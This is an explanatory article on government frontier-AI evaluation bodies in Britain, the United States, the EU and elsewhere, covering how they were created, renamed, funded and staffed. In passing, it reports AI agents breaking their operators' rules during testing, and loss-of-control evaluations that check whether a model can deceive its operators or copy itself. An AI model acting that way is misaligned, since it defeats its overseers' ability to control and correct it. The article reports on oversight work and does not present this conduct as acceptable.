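# Government evaluation and standards programmes for frontier AI: how they start, get funded and stop

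## What public AI evaluation and standards bodies do

Public AI evaluation and standards bodies are government organisations that test the most capable AI models and publish advice on how to build, secure and measure them. Two of the best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. Both began in 2023. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Neither body can force a company to hand over a model or prevent it from releasing one.

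A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, code and images rather than for one job, so the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Companies increasingly deploy them as agents, which carry out long chains of steps with little human prompting. A frontier model from two years ago is ordinary now, though its abilities haven't changed. Because developers don't build these models for a fixed list of tasks, they have no full list of what the models can do and find out partly by trying them.

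### Why governments run their own tests

Developers test their models and usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its capabilities, risks and tests. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, objected that nobody else was testing the models and that companies should not be left to judge their own work, UKAuthority reported in *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*.

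The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes a fuller case for public evaluation. Developers followed no common standard of quality or consistency, so their safety results were hard to compare. Most evaluations took place inside the companies, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify them. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, the tester has to know the right answer, and for the worst weapons governments hold that knowledge. The AI Security Institute has since added that an independent tester also chooses which risks to look for. A developer could honestly report every test it ran without running the ones that might produce awkward results.

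These arguments come from bodies justifying their own existence, and some are stronger than others. A private evaluation firm could also check a company's figures and compare them with a rival's. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article, says the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting such firms. In it, Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asks what role is left for government testing if they succeed. Companies can limit a private evaluator's access or drop it altogether, which is one reason to keep government testing. That reason is weaker when the government body works by consent, because it is then in much the same position.

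The argument from secrecy is stronger. The agreements NIST announced in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, and national security specialists from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A private firm could get some staff cleared for such work, but it would still depend on the government for the necessary knowledge.

Public evaluation bodies also help the government itself understand AI. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute as scientific capability inside government for understanding these systems as they evolve. A ministry that employs the testers, rather than buying in an audit, can ask them what a new model means on the day it comes out.

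When the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it warned that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work. It added that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

### Evaluation, guidelines, standards and regulation

Cars make a useful comparison, which the Associated Press draws. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration drives cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national safety standards. One agency measures and also obliges. For AI in the United States these jobs lie apart, and the vocabulary hides it, since a car safety "standard" is law while an AI "standard" from NIST's world is voluntary. Four activities need separate names:

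- **Evaluation** is measurement. Testers find out what a particular model does under particular conditions. When they do it before the developer releases the model, it is a pre-deployment evaluation.
- **A guideline** is advice that an agency publishes and nobody has to follow.
- **A technical standard** is a specification that companies, officials and researchers agree in a standards organisation. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.
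- **Regulation** is a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it.

Suppose a government worries that a new model can break into computer networks.

An evaluation of a model's hacking ability would give a success rate and explain how the testers got it. They might set the model hacking tasks of graded difficulty, or put it in a cyber range (a closed, simulated computer network) and record how far it gets. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make with prompts, tools and computing time to draw out the model's best performance, because a capable model with poor tools can look harmless. It also depends on the model's safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep it from helping with harmful requests). A model that refuses to hack may still be able to, so developers frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST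 explained in May 2026.

For example, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that in late 2025 models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. This evaluation result is not a guide to the models of 2026. It also places no duty on developers, who can change their safeguards in response or do nothing.

A guideline sets out what developers should do about a risk. The US centre wrote one, NIST AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of powerful models, and its second public draft has an appendix that applies the advice to cyber misuse. A newer set of ten voluntary practices, which ExecutiveGov described in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, covers agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it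 down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. NIST says the practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, so evaluation informs the advice even though the two are separate products.

A technical standard would set the method for an evaluation. For a test of hacking ability, it might specify how to grade the tasks, how many attempts the model gets, which tools and how much computing time it has, and how to report failed runs. A score of 50% from a government laboratory would then mean roughly the same thing as a score of 50% from a developer. At present, a reader has to check how each test was run before comparing the scores. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which is written at the European Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law.

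Regulation would require the developer to test for hacking ability and deal with what it finds, and would punish it for failing to do so. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine those that don't comply.

US federal policy has stopped short of this, although one arrangement loosely resembles it. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026 (Executive Order 14409) directed agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may decide whether to give the government access, for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing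 or preclearance.

The US centre's task list separates the activities in the same way. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guidelines, help with voluntary standards, and evaluations as the centre's work. It mentions regulation once, where it says the centre should guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

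Even people who want to keep the centre disagree about which activity matters most. At a House hearing in early 2026, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte valued the centre's evaluations as a toolbox for sector regulators. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. Obernolte's priority requires access to models and staff who can attack the models, whereas a centre focused on standards could do much of its work in committee.

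The scope of testing also differs between countries. The UK government's 2023 list of areas to test covered misuse, societal impacts such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The US centre's remit covers a narrower range of harms, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but it also includes assessing foreign models for backdoors and reporting on the state of international competition. The centre has published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

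### NIST and its older tests

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It maintains the country's reference measurements, helps keep official time, and brings companies together to agree specifications. In AI, its job is to develop voluntary standards, guidelines, best practices and risk-management frameworks with industry and others, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. It does not regulate AI developers.

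NIST has run open comparisons of speech recognition systems since the 1980s and of face recognition systems since the early 2000s. It kept back a set of recordings or photographs that no developer had seen, ran every entrant's system on the same material, scored the results with the same measure and published them. NIST set no pass mark, so a border agency choosing a face recognition product could judge the scores for itself, and a company near the bottom could see that it needed to improve. The US centre comes out of this tradition, and NIST still tests this way. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 the agency launched a testbed programme that measures model performance on data it holds back. Frontier models are harder to test by this method because some of the results are less clear-cut than whether two faces match. The help a model gives with a computer intrusion, for example, comes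 in degrees and varies with the tester's skill. A government that has measured such help also may not want to publish the details.

### The names

Both bodies have changed their names, for reasons that belong to the politics of 2025 and 2026.

| Country | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023 |
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
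| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute | 2023 |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |

The British dates come from the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* and from the AI Security Institute itself. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports the American name change of June 2025, which left the centre inside NIST. The latest name had appeared in the press by 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used it. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a companion group of outside organisations, was also renamed. It became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in spring 2026, as The National (2026)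 reported, and was called the SI Consortium by the autumn.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. It does not change statutes or require agencies to alter older documents, so the centre's reports from before the change still say CAISI and AI.

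In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system far beyond human ability in almost everything, but in US federal documents since that autumn it means whatever the statutory definition of AI already covered. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A federal guideline on "super intelligence" may therefore concern quite ordinary software, which can badly mislead a newcomer.

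### The life of a programme

A public AI evaluation programme usually starts with a decision by a president or a minister, without a statute of its own. It then needs money and staff. In the United States, Congress permits a programme to receive money through an authorisation and provides the money through a separate appropriation, and a programme can have one without the other. The programme must then persuade developers to show it their unreleased models before it can run evaluations and turn some of what it learns into guidelines and standards.

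An executive decision can undo a programme that an earlier one created, by revoking the order behind it, renaming the body or shelving its reports. Control can also move while the body stays open, as happened in the United States in 2026, when the White House and the security agencies took a larger part in model testing. If the public work stops, companies, regulators and other governments have to manage without it or find a substitute. Some legislators want to prevent that by codifying the programmes, or writing existing bodies and their duties into statute. Obernolte said at the 2026 hearing that he would introduce such a bill. He called it unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency.

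## How the programmes are created

The British, American and European programmes all began with an executive decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office six months before the AI Act became law, though people often assume the Act created it. By autumn 2026, neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress had passed a statute for its own programme.

### The United Kingdom: from industrial taskforce to safety institute

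The British institute started as a largely industrial project. On 24 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" was then the usual name for a large general-purpose model). According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services would launch within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British AI capability, and presented safety mostly as something the public and businesses needed before they would trust and adopt the technology. They modelled the taskforce on the Covid vaccine taskforce, and it reported directly to Sunak and Donelan.

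The taskforce's purpose shifted within two months. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and told him to concentrate on safety research ahead of an international summit that autumn. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says he had delegated authority so that he and his team could decide quickly. Hogarth also agreed to divest personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. By then, leading AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. They made this promise before the taskforce had a research team, and no law required them to keep it.

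On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its role in evaluating risk. It remained subject to ordinary Whitehall accountability. According to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a senior official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology oversaw the taskforce's civil servants and reported to the department's top official, who answers for its spending. The advisory board included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The taskforce was also still expected to work on public-sector uses of AI.

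Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute: third progress report*, credits Sunak and Donelan with the decision. They set out the plan in a command paper, which ministers can lay before Parliament without a vote. The new institute kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, and the department took back the work on public services and British AI capability. The UK government called the institute permanent, but promised funding for the rest of the decade only if that funding was still needed.

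At the summit, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. On 5 February 2024, Hogarth announced that pre-deployment testing had begun, with 23 technical researchers on staff. This was a little over nine months after the first funding and three months after the launch. He didn't name the models or give results, so outsiders couldn't check his claim. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published shortly before a second summit, in Seoul, that May, announced the institute's first technical post on results, which came from tests of models already released to the public. In *Our First Year*, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that it had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary.

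### The United States: an order, then an institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Three months earlier, his administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading American AI companies. The order went further in two sections relevant to these programmes (Federal Register, 2023).

In section 4.1, Biden gave the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely. NIST was to extend its risk management framework to generative AI, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities such as hacking, and write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

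In section 4.2 he told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the government. Reporting had to start within 90 days. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious security risks, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to disclose their training plans, their protections for the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and the results of their red-team tests.

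Neither section mentions an institute. The Commerce Department announced one on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the summit. The department said in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that the institute would sit inside NIST and support the responsibilities the order gave Commerce.

Under this arrangement, Commerce could compel companies to report on their own tests, but the institute could only ask for their models. Once NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, companies were to report how their models performed in tests based on it, so the order would have given otherwise voluntary guidance some legal force. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirmed that companies had reported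 test results, training plans and large computing clusters.

The institute had no leaders for its first three months. Raimondo introduced Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer on 7 February 2024, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The next day Raimondo launched a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to help develop measurement methods. NIST (2023) had called for members the day after the institute's announcement, asking them to sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. NIST reported that more than 600 organisations wrote in and over 200 had joined by the launch. Membership later reached about 280.

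That figure shows interest but is poor evidence of work done. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found in 2026 that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. By then NIST was reorganising the consortium into six task groups, on subjects from evaluation science to chemical and biological security.

The US AI Safety Institute needed agreements with developers before it could begin testing. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute's first published results from such a test were for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. The American and British institutes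 both examined it before release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the work as separate but complementary tests, so "joint" somewhat overstates the collaboration.

The United States announced an institute within two days but took about a year to complete a pre-deployment test. In October 2024, President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum that made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 three months later.

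### The European Union: an office waiting for its law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU hurried to finish it after ChatGPT's release, Daily Sabah (2024) reported. The Commission didn't want to wait for the law before preparing to apply it, so it created the AI Office through a separate and much shorter document, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) notes that the member states unanimously approved the Act about a week later. According to the encyclopaedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, the office's units and appointments took effect on 16 June 2024 and the Act came into force on 1 August.

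The European AI Office is a department of the European Commission and is not independent of it. According to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*, it belongs to the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology and works under that directorate's annual management plan. National authorities keep their own powers to supervise AI systems.

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission alone responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose models and enforcing their duties, and the Commission's AI Office does that work. A future Commission could rename the office or merge it into another unit with a new decision, about as easily as an American administration could rename an institute inside NIST. But the Commission would still have to supervise developers unless the European Parliament and the member states together removed that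 requirement.

This security took the EU years to establish. Developers' duties under the Act began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. The British institute had started testing unreleased models, with the companies' permission, two and a half years before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

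### Bodies in other countries

Other governments set up their own bodies soon after Bletchley, most of them also by executive action. These bodies mainly do research, test models and write guidance. None of the eight in the table can, on its own authority, order a developer to hand over a model.

| Country | Body and date | Host | Legal basis | Powers | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Research and guidance | Member of the International Network |
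| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Research and testing | Network member, publishing on how to test whole AI systems |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision; the AI Basic Act has provided for such an institute since January 2026 | Research and testing; the science ministry enforces the Act | Network member; the Network met in Seoul |
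| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Federal industry department | Government decision | Research and testing | Network member, publishing on what evaluators should disclose |
| India | AI Safety Institute, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, working through universities and other partners | Government decision | Research and guidance | Outside the Network |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, coordinating existing bodies | Government decision | Research and evaluation | Network member, publishing on how to test with few resources |
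| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | No single host; links existing universities and laboratories | No statute of its own | Research and international exchange | Outside the Network |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | Government decision | Testing and advice to regulators | Network member |

France and China took the lightest approach, grouping existing organisations under a shared name. This is quick and cheap and gives foreign governments a point of contact, but the new body depends on its members for staff and laboratories. South Korea is the clearest exception to the pattern of creating programmes by executive action, since it opened its institute first and then provided for one in a general AI law.

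### The International Network

Raimondo announced plans for a network of these bodies in May 2024, as the Seoul summit began, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Countries could join without a finished institute, as Australia did a year before announcing its own. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations.

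The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a joint test that October and November. Each ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. Anyone could download the model, so the teams didn't need special access from its developer. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded the choices they made, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

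The teams tested Llama to practise running an evaluation jointly, not to learn about the model. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model because they word the prompt differently, or because one accepts "12.0" as a correct answer and the other accepts only "12". Governments that want to rely on each other's results have to settle such details first. The teams learned little about Llama itself, and they acknowledged that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that good models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Network members ran two further exercises in 2025, one on how well models' safeguards work in different languages and one on AI agents.

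In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American bodies had already done with theirs. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also announced that Britain would become the Network's coordinator. The United States, which had brought the group together a year earlier, remained a member.

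The Network now works mainly on evaluation methods. At its 2026 meeting in Seoul, it presented its first best-practice guide, aimed at independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers how to choose benchmarks that suit a test's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation in stages and log the results. Members also published their own advice. The French institute suggested that evaluators with little time or computing power first work out which decision a test is meant to inform and what result would change it. The Canadian institute argued for disclosing as much as possible about methods while withholding weapons-related and cyber test data.

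This work is useful, and three national programmes with different politics could all agree to it. It also requires very little of them. Members plan to work next on agents, where the methods are less settled.

### Speed and durability

Signing the founding decision was the quick part everywhere. Most of the delay before a first test came from hiring people and getting access to models. A statute wouldn't have shortened the hiring, though it might have helped with access. This partly corrects the usual account of executive decisions, which is that they take months and can be reversed in a day, whereas statutes take years and last.

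Besides being faster, starting without a statute let ministers change their minds, which was useful in 2023 because governments were still working out what they wanted these programmes to do. The British programme went from procurement and pilots to safety testing in about six months. If Parliament had legislated in April 2023, it might well have created a body with a legal remit to build British AI and put it into public services.

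The claim about reversal holds better for orders than for the bodies created under them. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as CounselStack's copy of the US Code shows. He then ordered officials to review all actions taken under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The institute survived with a new name and mission, as MeriTalk pointed out. Commerce had set it up within an existing agency, so revoking the order removed its original justification without closing it. In Britain, the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the body its Conservative predecessor had created.

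Both bodies survived a change of government, but two cases are a small sample, and both bodies were young, cheap and useful to the new governments. Their survival still suggests that such bodies are more likely to be redirected than closed, because a president or minister who dislikes what one does can give it other work and has little reason to abolish it.

A statute protects against that if it fixes the duties, as the AI Act does. The European sequence also suggests that governments can have both speed and durability if they set up an office by decision and legislate while it hires. The legislation is the difficult step. The EU's law was almost finished when the Commission created the office, whereas Britain created its institute first. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power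 and independence. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the department.

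## How the programmes are paid for and staffed

UK AISI is funded from the budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the US centre from the budget of NIST. The British institute's share is several times larger. Ministers plan it years ahead, while Congress decides the US centre's share one fiscal year at a time, often after that year has begun.

### The British route

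The Treasury uses spending reviews to set each department's budget for several years at once, and the department divides its total among the bodies it runs or supports. The June 2025 review gave UK AISI £240 million, part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures that October. The institute had £66 million in 2025/26 (British financial years run from April to March) and would get £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30.

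The plan therefore cut the institute's budget by 9% in cash terms and then froze it. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, so the budget would fall by roughly a sixth in real terms. DSIT said the money would maintain current operations, but the same operations tend to get more expensive for this kind of body. Agents now work on longer tasks than the chatbots of 2023 did, so each test uses more computing time.

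DSIT's research budget was due to grow in real terms and total £58.5 billion over the four years. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of that. Of the nine lines in DSIT's published plan, only the institute's and the contribution to EU programmes were lower at the end of the period than in 2025/26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, would rise from £184 million to £400 million a year.

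DSIT also kept the freedom to move money between years, reuse underspends and withdraw funding from work that falls short of expectations. It asked readers to treat its figures as a guide. A four-year plan helps an institute hire people and start long projects, but ministers can still change it.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had also taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard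 against AI risks* reported. The technology trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) counted the award as a win.

The Treasury did not say how many years the institute's £120 million would cover, although in the same announcement it spread a smaller award, to the AI Economics Institute, over three years. Spread over the three full financial years left in the spending review, the £120 million would add £40 million a year and raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over two years, it would double the annual budget to £120 million, which would then fall back to £60 million unless ministers found more money.

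### The American route

In the US Congress, different committees write authorisations and appropriations. An authorisation may state how much Congress intends to spend on a programme, but the appropriation need not match it. Appropriations normally cover one fiscal year, which starts on 1 October.

A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, the centre would receive none of this money until appropriators provided it, and they could provide less. So far the centre has had appropriations but no authorisation of its own.

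The centre received $10 million in appropriations in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The White House had asked for cuts to NIST for fiscal 2026. Congressional negotiators rejected them and released their own deal in early January 2026, three months into the fiscal year. The deal gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research, including "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the centre, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* and Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, which quotes the exact wording. The centre therefore had no guaranteed minimum. The wording comes from the explanatory statement that accompanies the act, which agencies usually follow but which doesn't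 normally have the force of law.

American agencies have less freedom than DSIT to move money around. MeriTalk reported that under the fiscal 2026 deal, an agency needs congressional approval to eliminate a programme or to cut its staff or funding by more than 5%. That gives the centre some protection during the year, but NIST could argue that spending less than an "up to" amount isn't a cut.

The position for fiscal 2027 was still open in mid-November 2026:

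| Proposal | What it offers NIST |
|---|---|
| White House request | $854 million in all, with the AI programme rising from $56 million to $73 million |
| House bill | $725 million for research and measurement, a cut of $119 million |
| Senate committee draft | $1.1 billion in all |

The request comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the House figure from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies summary*, and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Senate summary lists AI among the fields the money should support but gives no amount for the centre.

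The White House request would increase funding for only one NIST programme, AI, while cutting the agency's total budget by more than half. About $663 million of that cut is one-off projects that Congress had added. Biotechnology measurement would shrink by about a third, and cybersecurity would lose $4.5 million. The centre tests models for biological and hacking risks, so the request would enlarge NIST's AI staff while cutting the research programmes best placed to advise them.

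Congress had passed none of the regular fiscal 2027 spending bills when the year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government was running on a continuing resolution until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). This is a stopgap law that generally holds spending near the previous year's level. The centre therefore continues on roughly $10 million a year without knowing whether it will get an increase.

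### The loan

The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting the appropriation and half of the loan.

Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernise their technology. The General Services Administration, which handles the government's property and purchasing, oversees it. Borrowers must repay at least part of the money. In February 2024 the administration set a minimum repayment of 50% for new investments, and in May 2025 it began to favour full repayment, with exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

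The loan therefore gives the centre money earlier more than it increases the total. If NIST had to repay all of it, the repayment would equal a full year of the centre's appropriation. The centre also can't count on a second loan, because Congress gave the fund only $5 million of new money for fiscal 2026, half the size of the centre's loan, and both chambers have proposed the same amount for 2027.

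### How far apart the budgets are

UK AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is about $88 million, at about $1.34 to the pound. That is nearly nine times the centre's $10 million appropriation, or about six times the $15 million that includes a year of the loan. Press reports can therefore correctly give quite different ratios. Transformer used the second, writing that the British institute had almost six times the funding.

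| UK AISI's yearly budget | In dollars | Against $10m | Against $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66m (2025/26) | $88m | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60m (plan for 2026/27) | $80m | 8.0 times | 5.4 times |
| £100m (if the extra £120m runs over three years) | $134m | 13.4 times | 8.9 times |

UK AISI is clearly much better funded than the US centre, but none of these ratios, including the ninefold one, measures testing capacity very well. UK AISI covers a wider range of harms and spends some of its money on research grants to outside scientists. Both bodies also use resources paid for from other budgets. The British spending review separately funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a set of national supercomputers that the institute can use. The US centre uses the TRAINS Taskforce to borrow weapons and intelligence specialists employed by other agencies.

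### Staff and pay

These bodies mainly need people who can draw out a model's most harmful behaviour and interpret the results. UK AISI has grown considerably since its first tests and says it now has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reported in 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times the US centre's staff. With almost six times the funding, it would have up to twice as much to spend per employee.

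NIST's budget request gives a rough idea of what American staff cost. The agency's whole AI programme, which includes the centre, had 93 positions in fiscal 2026. NIST asked for 34 more along with $16.1 million, or about $470,000 a position. That is far more than a federal salary because it also covers computing, equipment, contracts and overheads. At the same rate, $10 million would support about 21 people and $15 million about 32. These figures are estimates rather than headcounts, but they are consistent with the British comparison.

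AI developers can easily pay more than either government. UK AISI's advertisements for research posts have offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000, much of it an allowance on top of civil service pay. That is high for the civil service, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that experts in testing could easily make more money in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wanted the centre to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" and agreed that this takes resources.

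Low pay hasn't kept all good people away. Transformer credited the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Government testers see unreleased models from several competing companies and may work with classified information, which no single developer can offer them. Some also think the work needs doing. But a team of a few dozen is fragile, because it may have only one or two people who know how to test for a particular risk. Congress renews the budget every year, usually late, which makes it harder to promise a replacement a job.

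Tours of duty would solve part of this problem but create another. People who recently worked for a developer know how current models work and how to get the most out of them, and that knowledge quickly becomes outdated. But a tester who expects to return to industry in two years has a reason not to embarrass a future employer, and will leave with an understanding of the government's methods. Governments can reduce these risks by not assigning such testers to their former employers' models, though a very small team may have nobody else to do the work.

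### Computing and contracts

Testers run a hacking task many times, because a model that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth attempt. Each attempt at a long agent task can take hours, so a testing body that runs out of computing time may stop before it has seen a model's best performance.

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own machines and gives testers access, but testers have to find their own machines for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In February 2026 NIST asked companies whether they could run open-weight models for the centre, Hansen reported in MeriTalk. It wanted contractors who could set up newly released models quickly, check that they were running correctly, expand capacity at short notice and avoid keeping the data that passed through.

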